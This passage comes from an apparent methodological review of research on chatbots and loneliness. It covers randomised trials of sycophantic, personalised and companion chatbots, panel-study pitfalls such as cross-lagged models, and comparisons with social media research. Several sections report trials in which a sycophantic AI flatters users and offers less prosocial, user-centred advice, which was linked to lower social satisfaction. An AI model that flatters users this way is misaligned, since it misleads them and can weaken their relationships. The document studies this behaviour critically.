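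The comparison also can't show whether chatting reduces the time people spend with others. If both chatbots replaced the same number of phone calls to friends, the two groups would report equal time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the shift as perceptual rather than behavioural. That is reasonable for the difference between the two chatbots, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of using either one.

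They attribute the lower satisfaction to a change in how much more understood people felt by the people in their lives than by the AI. This difference was 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 with the sycophantic AI. In a statistical model, the narrowing accounted for 41% of the loss of satisfaction. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but it was still more than half of the total. The trial also did not randomise how understood people felt. Someone who fell out with a friend that week, for example, would have felt both less understood and less satisfied, whatever the AI did.

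The trial did not measure people's willingness to repair a quarrel, so the main result of Cheng and colleagues remains untested over weeks. It seems worth testing because people with the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, and an analysis found that its advice was less prosocial and more focused on the user than the other chatbots' advice.

#### Choosing after three short chats

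In study 5, each of 500 people talked to all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to cite useful advice.

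Each of those conversations lasted only three turns, so the choice shows which style makes the best first impression. That impression can fade. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm model lost much of its advantage in engagement. People who had used all three styles for a month might choose differently.

### Five days of personalised advice

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, shows that a first session can be misleading. Its 992 participants discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot was given no information about them, a second group's was given summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's was given a profile based on a long questionnaire.

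After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.34 points if the chatbot had memory and 0.39 if it used a profile. Researchers who ran only that session would have concluded that personalisation makes people less willing to take advice. But willingness rose in all three groups over the following days, and it rose faster in the profile group, which had closed about half of its gap with the ordinary group by the fifth day. The memory group's lower willingness on the first day is odd, because its chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suggest that the model's instructions for personalising may have caused it.

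Otherwise personalisation made little difference. It did not significantly change how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they regretted disclosing, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted from it in a final task. Kirk and colleagues had also found that memory did not change people's health or engagement. Self-reports may have missed an increase in disclosure. People with the memory chatbot did not report disclosing more, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster than in the ordinary group. That analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the groups' average counts was just short of significance after correction.

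The largest changes happened in every group. Over the five days, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and to see it as more competent and useful. They also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI. The researchers attribute such changes to repeated exposure, but everyone had the same number of sessions and no group went without AI, so some of the rise may come from getting used to the study and its questions.

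The most worrying result needs the same caution. People in the ordinary and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice after the trial than before it. The profile group did not show the same decline for friends and experts. Only the comparison between groups rests on random assignment, and after correction the difference was significant for experts but not for friends.

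### Loneliness after a chat and after a month

The short and long studies suggest opposite effects on loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship or emotional support. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity.

| Activity for 15 minutes | Before | After | Change |
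|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The fall after the AI chat corresponds to a $d$ of 0.25. As with flattery, how large the benefit looks depends on the comparison. The chatbot did 11.7 points better than sitting alone without a phone, but only 3.7 points better than YouTube. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the second difference runs from about −1 to 8, so the experiment does not establish that a chatbot relieves loneliness more than videos do. Only 54 people remained in the chatbot group after the researchers excluded about half of all recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the procedure. The results held when the excluded recruits were included in the analysis.

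In a second experiment, people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with a companion based on GPT-4 that remembered earlier conversations. A control group only reported their loneliness once a day. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the chats and 30.7 after them ($d$ = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each of the other six.

This experiment repeated the single-session result seven times but did not show that people became less lonely from one day to the next. If the relief had lasted overnight, people in the chatbot group should have started each session less lonely than the control group. Their average before the chats was 36.6, which is between the control group's ratings of 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, perhaps because being asked about one's feelings every day can feel caring. The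 published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the effect as "momentary reductions".

#### A month of daily personal conversations

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes the 28-day experiment on 12,365 French adults that Fortune reported. Being assigned to have personal conversations with AI made people lonelier and less satisfied with life.

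According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, the researchers asked half the participants to have at least one brief conversation a day with an AI about their own lives, such as their feelings, goals or worries, and the other half to use AI as usual. The first group could use any AI tool and talk for as long as they liked. Both groups kept a private daily record of whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they measured compliance by the number of days people reported at the end. Personal use of AI rose substantially in the first group.

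The abstract describes the effects as "consistently adverse" but does not give their sizes. With so many people, the effects could be statistically significant even if hardly anyone would notice them. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that 8,000 people completing the study would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If loneliness ratings on a scale of 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.5, that is 0.15 points. With 10,000 people or more, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would be significant.

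The direction of the effect is more credible because the researchers did not predict one in their plan. They suggested that the conversations might help by giving people structure and a responsive listener, or hurt by encouraging them to brood or replacing company. They also suggested that an AI might side with users in conflicts and reinforce their grievances. Fréget gave Fortune a similar explanation, and *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the remark that someone who ruminates may become "slightly less inclined to go out". The trial can't isolate flattery as the cause because the researchers did not assign people to more or less flattering chatbots.

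#### Smaller trials with human and non-AI comparators

Two smaller trials found that using a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a University of British Columbia news release, describes a two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-semester students. Every day, some students texted another student, some chatted with a supportive AI called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. After two weeks, only those who texted another student were less lonely, though chatting with Sam left people in a better mood than journaling did.

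The human partners had an advantage that isn't mentioned in the release's headline. According to Metko, who summarised the trial for the newsletter BrainPost, the paired students met in person at the start. They were strangers, but they were on the same campus and could become friends. The researchers caution that their trial doesn't show that chatbots cause harm, and that more isolated people, such as some older adults, might benefit from them.

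In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the Replika group had a stronger desire for company and support (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By the third week this difference was no longer significant, so ending the trial after one week would have led to a different conclusion about this measure.

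People who saw Replika as more humanlike also believed it had affected their relationships more. But their scores on the separate social health scale did not follow this pattern, and people who attributed a mind to the word games also reported larger effects from the games. So asking people how much a chatbot has changed their relationships is a poor substitute for measuring the relationships.

Neither of these null results contradicts the French trial, because both studies could easily have missed a harm of 0.06 standard deviations or an equally small benefit. With about 100 students per group, the 95% interval for a difference between Sam and the journal would extend about 0.28 standard deviations either way without further adjustment. For the Replika trial, which 155 people completed, the interval extends about 0.31 either way.

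#### Taking AI away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (estimate −0.10, $p$ = 0.03). Participants who took it also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

Unlike the other trials, this one started from people's existing habits. Most participants (84%) used AI most often for productivity rather than companionship. Some wrote that without it, they had asked other people for help with tasks. If that is why they felt less lonely, an AI can replace human company without flattering people or encouraging them to brood.

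Two weeks after people had gone back to AI, the estimate was −0.16, with an interval of about −0.30 to −0.02. The earlier estimate's interval was about −0.19 to −0.01. Both intervals are wide and they overlap, so there is no good evidence that the benefit grew. If it did grow, people may have kept up the contacts they had made.

### Why the signs differ

The trials differ in too many ways besides duration to show that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short run and cause it in the long run.

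| Trial | Chatbot | Compared with | Participants | When people rated their loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | A caring companion | A daily questionnaire | Paid online workers | Just before and just after each chat |
| Fréget and colleagues, 28 days | Any tool they liked | Usual life, including usual AI use | French adults from an online panel | After four weeks, about the past two |
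| UBC, two weeks | A supportive friend | A journal or a fellow student | First-semester students | Before the trial and on day 15 |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Replika | Word games | Paid online workers | On days 1, 7, 14 and 21 |

The timing of the question may explain much of the conflict. Suppose a chat lowers loneliness by 5.9 points, as in the week-long experiment, and the relief lasts two hours. If the habit of chatting also made someone 0.85 points lonelier during their other 14 waking hours, perhaps because they called friends less, they would be slightly lonelier on average over the day. They would then be correct to report feeling less lonely straight after a chat and slightly lonelier when asked about the past two weeks.

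The studies also gave participants different instructions. De Freitas and colleagues let people talk about whatever they liked with a companion that took an interest in them, while Fréget and colleagues asked people to talk about themselves every day, whether or not they had anything on their minds. Having to discuss their worries every day could itself make people lonelier, and a control group that wrote about the same subjects in a private diary would test this. Researchers could also ask both groups to rate their loneliness at random times of day, which would record in the same trial the relief after a chat and people's mood during the rest of the day.

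Despite these differences, people in the trials often felt better after a chat, but a mood rating taken right then is a poor surrogate for lasting well-being. Li's students were in a better mood but no less lonely, and the French participants found their conversations pleasant while their life satisfaction fell. Kirk and colleagues also found an immediate lift but no gain in health after four weeks.

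### Assigned groups and the people who leave

Fréget and colleagues chose the intention-to-treat effect as their main target before the trial began. It is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied:

$$\text{ITT} = E[\,Y \mid \text{asked to chat daily}\,] - E[\,Y \mid \text{asked to carry on as usual}\,].$$

Suppose, for example, that daily chats have no effect on loneliness, but a third of the people in the chat group soon quit because they have busy social lives. Those who quit average 30 on a 100-point loneliness scale, and the rest average 39. The control group contains the same mix of people, so both groups average 36 and the intention-to-treat effect is correctly zero. An analyst who kept only the people who went on chatting would compare their average of 39 with the control group's 36 and wrongly conclude that chatbots make people lonelier.

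The drawback is that this estimates the effect of the request to chat, which may be smaller than the effect of chatting. If the chat group had personal conversations on 18 of the 28 days and the control group on three, an effect of 0.06 would reflect only 15 extra days. Scaling it up to 28 days gives 0.11, but this assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the number of days and that the request changed people only through the conversations. The second assumption could be wrong, because a daily reminder to reflect on one's problems might itself have an effect.

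A full intention-to-treat analysis requires final answers from everyone, including people who drop out and don't give any. In the week-long companion experiment, 23% of the chatbot group and 14% of the control group dropped out, and the main analysis covered only those who completed all seven days. Fréget and colleagues planned to check for this problem with Lee bounds. This method removes people from the group with the higher return rate until the rates match. It does this twice, once removing the highest scorers and once the lowest, and reports the range between the two results.

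With return rates of 77% and 86%, this could move the difference between the groups by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. That is the worst case, and De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they included the dropouts. Their before-and-after comparison within each session also doesn't depend on equal dropout. But even slightly unequal dropout matters when effects are very small. If 85% of one group and 80% of the other returned, the bounds would extend about 0.12 standard deviations either way, twice the effect that the French trial aimed to detect.

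In the sycophancy trial, about 84% of people in the AI groups finished all 12 sessions, and 90% of the no-AI group filled in both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues included every answer people gave before leaving and assumed that those who left would have continued like similar people who stayed. This assumption fails if, for instance, people left because the AI's advice had gone badly wrong.

### From paid sessions to years of use

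Participants can also use other chatbots outside the trial. If someone has ten personal conversations a week with their usual AI and four in the trial, only four of the 14 differ between the groups, which dilutes any effect. Participants in a neutral group may get plenty of flattery elsewhere. The Google DeepMind researchers asked about outside use and found that adjusting for it did not change their results. That is reassuring, but if the trial changed how much people used other chatbots, the adjustment could distort the comparison.

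Payment keeps people in a trial after they would have lost interest. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, and Guingrich and Graziano paid $110 plus weekly bonuses and checked time-stamped screenshots. Guingrich and Graziano's participants used the assigned app or game on 6.6 days a week, which few people would do unpaid with an app they hadn't chosen. Scripted topics can bias the results in either direction. The doubtful decisions in the sycophancy trial gave flattery more opportunity to do harm than typical conversations do, but people probably cared less about a topic from a list than about an ongoing quarrel of their own.

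The result on social satisfaction should be replicated before anyone relies on it. Ibrahim and colleagues listed the measure in advance but labelled it exploratory, and they corrected its $p$-value of 0.022 for the number of chatbots compared but not for the number of outcomes. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one $p$-value that low is about 20%.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these trials. De Freitas and colleagues used a GPT-3 model for the 15-minute experiment, and the sycophancy trial in early 2026 used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The researchers set the degree of flattery through instructions, so the comparison between a flattering and a neutral AI may still hold for newer systems. Newer models are more likely to have changed how well people feel understood by an AI, and so how it compares with their friends.

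Three weeks is also very short compared with how long a habit can last. If the effect of flattery grew by 0.01 standard deviations a week, it would grow by about half a standard deviation in a year, which is a large change. But a trial with 340 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting growth between the first and third weeks only if the effect grew by about 0.08 standard deviations a week, assuming people's ratings in different weeks correlate at 0.7. Finding no growth over three weeks is therefore compatible with an effect that stays small for years and with one that becomes serious. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise leave open whether the effects would intensify or level off.

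### The predictions compared

The table covers the outcomes for which at least one kind of study has a result. "Unclear" means that the studies asked different questions.

| Outcome | After a single session | After repeated sessions | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from a sycophantic AI | More emotional support than from neutral AI (Ibrahim and colleagues) | People felt more understood by it, increasingly so | Yes |
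| Turning to AI for advice | Stronger intention to return than after disapproval (Cheng and colleagues) | Weaker preference for human advice than with neutral AI (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Yes in direction, with different comparators |
| Certainty | Higher than with neutral AI | No significant difference from neutral AI | No |
| Being understood by other people | People expected it to take more effort | No significant change in how understood they felt | Unclear |
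| Contact with other people | People felt they had talked enough | No significant change in time with others | Unclear |
| Satisfaction with social contact | Not measured | Lower than with neutral AI, on an exploratory measure | No prediction to test |
| Willingness to repair a quarrel | Lower than after disapproval (Cheng and colleagues) | Not measured | Untested |
| Taking personalised advice | Less willing than with an ordinary chatbot (*Tailored to you*) | Gap about halved in the profile group by day five | Partly |
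| Loneliness straight after a chat | Lower (De Freitas and colleagues) | Lower after each daily chat for a week | Yes |
| Loneliness over the following weeks | Not measured, though relief after a chat suggests a fall | Higher (Fréget and colleagues) or no significant effect (UBC; Guingrich and Graziano) | No, if one extrapolates from the relief |

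## Reading panel surveys and natural experiments

Few randomised trials of chatbots have lasted longer than a month. To follow people for a year or more, researchers mostly use panel studies, which question the same people several times. Participants use whichever chatbot they like, for their own problems and for as long as they want, so researchers can observe habits that no trial could assign. But without random assignment, researchers must rely on statistical adjustment alone to remove earlier differences between heavy and light users.

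Repeated questioning at least establishes the order of events. If people who used a chatbot heavily in January are lonelier in May than those who used it lightly, their loneliness in May can't have caused their use in January. But people who are lonely in May were mostly lonely in January too, and that earlier loneliness may have led them to the chatbot.

### How the cross-lagged model goes wrong

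Researchers usually deal with this by fitting a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

$$\text{loneliness}_2 = a\,\text{loneliness}_1 + b\,\text{use}_1 + \text{error}$$

$$\text{use}_2 = c\,\text{use}_1 + d\,\text{loneliness}_1 + \text{error}$$

If every variable is measured in standard deviations, a $b$ of 0.1 means that, among people who were equally lonely at first, those who used the chatbot one standard deviation more were 0.1 standard deviations lonelier later. Researchers often interpret $b$ as the effect of use on loneliness and $d$ as the effect of loneliness on use.

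Suppose, however, that neither affects the other. Each score is the sum of a stable trait, which makes up 60% of the variance, and noise that is new at every wave. The two traits correlate at 0.5, perhaps because shy people tend to be lonelier and also prefer typing to talking. Loneliness in January then correlates at 0.6 with loneliness in May, and use correlates with loneliness at $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, whether in the same month or not. The standard regression formula gives

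$$b = \frac{0.3 - 0.6 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.3^2} = \frac{0.12}{0.91} \approx 0.13.$$

The model therefore returns a "lagged effect" of 0.13 even though there is no effect. Suppose two people have the same loneliness score in January, but one uses a chatbot much more. That score could come from a lonely person having a good week or a contented person having a bad one. If lonely people tend to use chatbots more, the heavier user is more likely to be the lonely person having a good week. By May the good week is over and that person's score has risen, although the chatbot had no effect. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* explains such results the same way, as regression to the mean.

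By symmetry, $d$ is also 0.13, so an unwary researcher would wrongly report that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error. With 1,000 people, the 95% interval for $b$ would run from about 0.08 to 0.18, and with more people it would narrow around 0.13.

In examples of this kind, the false effect depends on only two correlations. If $r$ is the correlation between use and loneliness at one wave and $s$ is the correlation of loneliness with itself across waves, then

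$$b = \frac{r(1-s)}{1-r^2}.$$

Readers can put a panel study's published correlations into this formula to check whether the reported effect is larger than stable traits alone would produce.

The problem appears to be common in real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, all with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70. The model produced a significant "causal" effect in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Some of those variables may influence each other, but it is implausible that 98% of the pairs do.

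### Comparing people with their own average

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, proposed a version that separates stable differences between people from changes within each person. It splits person $i$'s loneliness $L$ and use $U$ at wave $t$ into the average for that wave, the person's own stable level and a temporary deviation:

$$L_{it} = \mu_t + u_i + l_{it}, \qquad U_{it} = \nu_t + v_i + c_{it}.$$

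The stable levels $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the "random intercepts" in the name of the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. The model then estimates the lagged effects from the deviations alone:

$$l_{it} = a\,l_{i,t-1} + b\,c_{i,t-1} + \text{error}.$$

Here $b$ is a within-person effect. It measures whether people who use a chatbot more than is usual for them become lonelier than is usual for them. In the worked example, the deviations are pure noise, so $b$ is correctly zero. The method needs at least three waves, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that small samples with fewer than four waves can give unstable results.

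Richard Lucas went further in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (2023). In his simulations, which used realistic assumptions, the older model was very likely to produce spurious effects and sometimes understated real ones.

Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021) still recommend the older model for questions about differences between people, such as whether people with low self-esteem are more likely than others to become depressed. In *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*, they compared seven models using data on self-esteem and depression from ten samples of between 326 and 8,259 people. The random-intercept model fitted the data better, but the older one gave more consistent effects from sample to sample.

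Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) used the same data to criticise the older model and said that psychologists had ignored objections to it for four decades. The consistency that Orth and colleagues found is also weak evidence for the model, since the worked example would give about 0.13 in every large sample. The defence is stronger if the aim is only prediction. A doctor could use the fact that heavy chatbot users are more likely to be lonely next year, even if chatbots do not cause the loneliness.

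*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, argues that researchers can often deal with differences between people by measuring and adjusting for them. For chatbots, that would mean asking about shyness, health, living alone and anything else that might lead to both chatbot use and loneliness, because leaving out such a factor can bias the results.

The random-intercept model can miss the effects of long-standing habitual use. A man who has talked to a chatbot every night for two years, and lost touch with his friends during the first, might enter a panel with high use and high loneliness, neither of which changes much afterwards. The model assigns both to his stable levels, so he contributes almost nothing to the estimated effect, even if the chatbot caused his loneliness. The older model uses the difference between him and other people, but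 can't distinguish him from someone who was lonely long before chatbots existed. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, therefore asks researchers to think harder about the timescale of the process they study and to consider other designs.

#### Bad spells that last for months

A within-person comparison removes stable differences between people, but not the effects of things that change over time. Suppose that bad spells account for half of the within-person variance in both chatbot use and loneliness, and that their severity correlates at 0.5 from one wave to the next. Regressing one wave's deviations on those from the wave before would then give a lagged effect of 0.17, again even though neither chatbot use nor loneliness influences the other.

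*Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in simulations that the newer model can produce such false effects. It also re-examined a study of 1,856 Dutch teenagers that had concluded that higher self-esteem reduces problematic eating. The check reverses time. If self-esteem reduces emotional eating, then of two teenagers who end up with the same level of emotional eating, the one with higher self-esteem should have started at a higher level.

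| Within-person estimate for self-esteem | Sign if it reduces emotional eating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link with later eating, adjusting for earlier eating | Negative | −0.12 |
| Link with earlier eating, adjusting for later eating | Positive | −0.12 |
| Link with the change in eating, unadjusted | Negative | +0.06 |

Two of the three estimates have the wrong sign, so the original result may be an artefact. The check would also cast doubt on the result in the worked example about loneliness, because the forward and backward estimates are both 0.13. But the check can wrongly reject a real effect, since any existing correlation between two variables pushes both estimates in the same direction.

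Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2024), in *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component*, discuss how the random-intercept model can indicate stable traits that don't exist. *Typical Patterns of Stability in Longitudinal Data* examined more than 400 variables from a 22-year Australian panel, found that their stability often did not match what the common models assume, and recommends models that also include a component for temporary states. An effect that appears under only one model is therefore weak evidence.

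### Violent games and later aggression

The dispute over violent games moved to panel studies after researchers began to doubt the laboratory experiments. For *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (2018), Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 panel studies with over 17,000 participants, mostly children and teenagers. After adjustment for earlier aggression, playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with a standardised coefficient of 0.106. With all the other adjustments available in the studies, the coefficient fell to 0.078 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.102).

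Stable traits could explain figures this small. If violent play and aggression correlate at 0.2 at any one time, and aggression correlates with itself at 0.6 across waves, the formula gives a false effect of 0.083. A real effect could produce the same coefficient, but the narrow interval doesn't rule out a false one, and more studies of the same kind would repeat the error.

Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson (2020) found a weaker relationship in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* Across 28 samples with about 21,000 young people, the average correlation was 0.059. In an exploratory analysis, it was 0.012 (−0.010 to 0.034) in the studies that followed the most good practices.

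They also found smaller effects in studies with longer intervals and took this as evidence against accumulation. This inference is shaky because a child's answer about games at 12 is a poor guide to what the child played at 13, 14 and 15. Early play could therefore predict aggression less well over longer intervals even if continued play had a growing effect. To test for accumulation, researchers would need to compare children who kept playing with similar children who stopped.

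In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games* (2019), Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele re-examined several of the competing meta-analyses. They concluded that all of them pointed to effects that usually increase aggression but are almost always quite small. The camps disagree less about the numbers than about how to describe them. However, agreement about the size of a coefficient doesn't settle whether it measures an effect of the games or a difference between children who choose them and children who don't.

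### Social media and adolescents' life satisfaction

Research on social media adopted the within-person approach earlier. In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, Amy Orben, Tobias Dienlin and Andrew Przybylski (2019) applied the random-intercept model to annual survey answers from 12,672 British 10- to 15-year-olds in a national household panel. When adolescents used social media more than usual, their life satisfaction a year later was typically lower by about 0.05 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra use. Life satisfaction also seemed to influence social media use, and the results varied with gender and with how the researchers measured and adjusted the variables.

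A coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to a quarter of one per cent of the variance. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues argued in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), a critique of related work by Orben and Przybylski, that shares of variance make serious harms look trivial. They also argued that pooling boys with girls, or social media with other screen time, hides the strongest links. Their point about variance is sound, as the example of batting averages showed. But most of their evidence compared heavy with light users at one time, so selection could have inflated the links they found.

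In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues later looked for ages at which young people are more sensitive to social media. Higher use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both sexes at 19. Averaging over all adolescents had hidden this pattern. But with so many combinations of age and sex, some would probably have stood out by chance, so the particular ages need confirmation in other data.

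#### When people misjudge their own use

Nearly all these panels relied on people's estimates of their own use. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) pooled studies that compared such estimates with device logs and found an average correlation of only 0.38. Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about things like loss of control, correlated even less with the logs.

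If the errors were purely random, they would shrink any real association, so a measured coefficient of −0.05 would correspond to about −0.13 for actual use ($0.05 / 0.38 \approx 0.13$). This correction assumes that self-reports measure changes in a person's use as accurately as differences between people, which may not be true.

Errors related to mood are more serious. Someone who feels miserable may remember both more hours on the phone and fewer enjoyable evenings with friends. Because mood skews both answers, it can create an association where none exists. So unreliable reports of use do not necessarily make a study's estimate conservative, though researchers sometimes claim they do.

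Chatbots make this problem easier to solve. Companies keep records of every message, and ChatGPT users can download their conversation histories and give them to researchers. Unlike screen-time logs, those histories would also show what people used the chatbot for. However, people willing to share their private conversations may not resemble other users.

### Panels of chatbot users

The longest panel on chatbots and loneliness is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom (50%), the United States (28%), Canada (14%) and Australia (8%). The survey had four waves over 12 months, four months apart. Of the participants, 979 completed all four waves and another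 466 completed three.

Participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months, for instance for advice on life decisions, regular chats or company. They also rated how emotionally isolated they had felt and answered a broader set of questions about social connection.

| Measure of loneliness | Did it predict later social use of chatbots? | Did social use of chatbots predict it later? |
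|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolated people increased their use | Yes, isolation increased |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes, less connected people increased their use | No significant link |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to the stability of the two measures. Feeling socially connected is part of a person's self-image, which a few months of chatting are unlikely to change, whereas feeling isolated shifts more easily. That is plausible, but a single question is also more sensitive to mood on the day. The difference could also be due to chance.

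Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. The abstract gives the direction of the links but not their size, and with this many people and waves, a coefficient well below 0.1 could be statistically significant. Only 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially in any given wave, which means that much of the sample contributed little information about changes in use.

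The findings concern increases in people's chatbot use and isolation. This suggests change within people, which would rule out the simplest explanation, that chatbot users are lonelier by nature. But a bad spell lasting months could still cause both increases. Folk and Dunn checked for this by asking about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. People who had broken up with a partner felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, which counts against break-ups as the hidden cause. Slower changes, such as a friendship cooling or depression setting in, are harder to capture with a list of events.

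The four-month gap also limits which effects the panel could detect. If talking to a chatbot makes someone lonelier within days, a lagged coefficient will miss most of the association because use and isolation will rise in the same four-month period. The result agrees in direction with the month-long trial by Fréget and colleagues, but the trial measured loneliness at the end of the conversations rather than four months later. The two studies therefore support each other much more on whether chatbots can increase loneliness than on how long the increase lasts.

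Combining advice, chat and companionship in one measure could hide opposite effects. The Association for Psychological Science also describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have it than those who talked to the AI about something irrelevant. A panel survey that counted both such preparation and nightly companionship as "social use" would average their effects.

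#### Other panels with mixed results

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and matched the answers of 1,200 people across all waves. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted greater anxiety about social interaction at the next wave, and this anxiety predicted loneliness.

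Hu measured how supported students felt, whereas Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots. The results don't conflict directly, because someone can use a chatbot often without feeling supported. Hu's main analysis used the older cross-lagged model, and the random-intercept version did not converge (the software could not find a stable solution). Stable differences between students could therefore explain the links, for example if socially anxious students find a chatbot's support more appealing. Hu also recruited whole classes but had no record of which class each student was in, so the analysis could not account for similarities between classmates, and its tests probably overstate statistical significance.

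*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and their loneliness was in turn linked to lower well-being. This indirect link did not appear over the six months. The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-lived, but the same pattern would arise if ChatGPT had no effect and lonelier people simply asked it for advice more often. The study also linked programming with ChatGPT to falling well-being over time, independently of loneliness, but it examined seven kinds of use, so one such result could easily be chance.

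Even the sign of an effect may depend on who is in the panel. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied the random-intercept model to 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98 over about a decade. More social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness at the next wave (−0.07). This result is a poor forecast for AI, because video calls connect older people with their grandchildren, whereas a chatbot doesn't connect its user with other people. But it is a good reason not to assume that screen time must make people lonelier.

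### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

In a natural experiment, something outside people's control determines who gets access to a technology, or when. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then spread to other American colleges in stages. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, combines this timetable with a large national survey of college students' health.

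The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective on average, so comparing them directly with the others would be misleading. Braghieri and colleagues compared changes instead, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with Facebook}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{still without}}.$$

Suppose that the share of students reporting depression rises from 25% to 28% at colleges that get Facebook, and from 20% to 21% at colleges still waiting for it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two percentage points. Subtracting one increase from the other removes the five-point gap that existed beforehand, along with anything that made students everywhere more depressed that year.

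Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. More students also reported that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Further analyses pointed to unfavourable comparisons with other students as the likely reason.

The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in parallel at both kinds of college. The assumption would fail if, for example, competition for grades was becoming fiercer at selective colleges in those years. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before Facebook arrived, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

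This estimate is about as large as the 0.09 in the deactivation trial by Allcott and colleagues, in which people left Facebook while their friends stayed. But when Facebook reached a college, it changed social life for everyone there, including students who never joined. A natural experiment can include such effects in its estimate, which a trial that randomises individuals can't detect. AI could have similar effects if people who confide in chatbots become less available to their friends.

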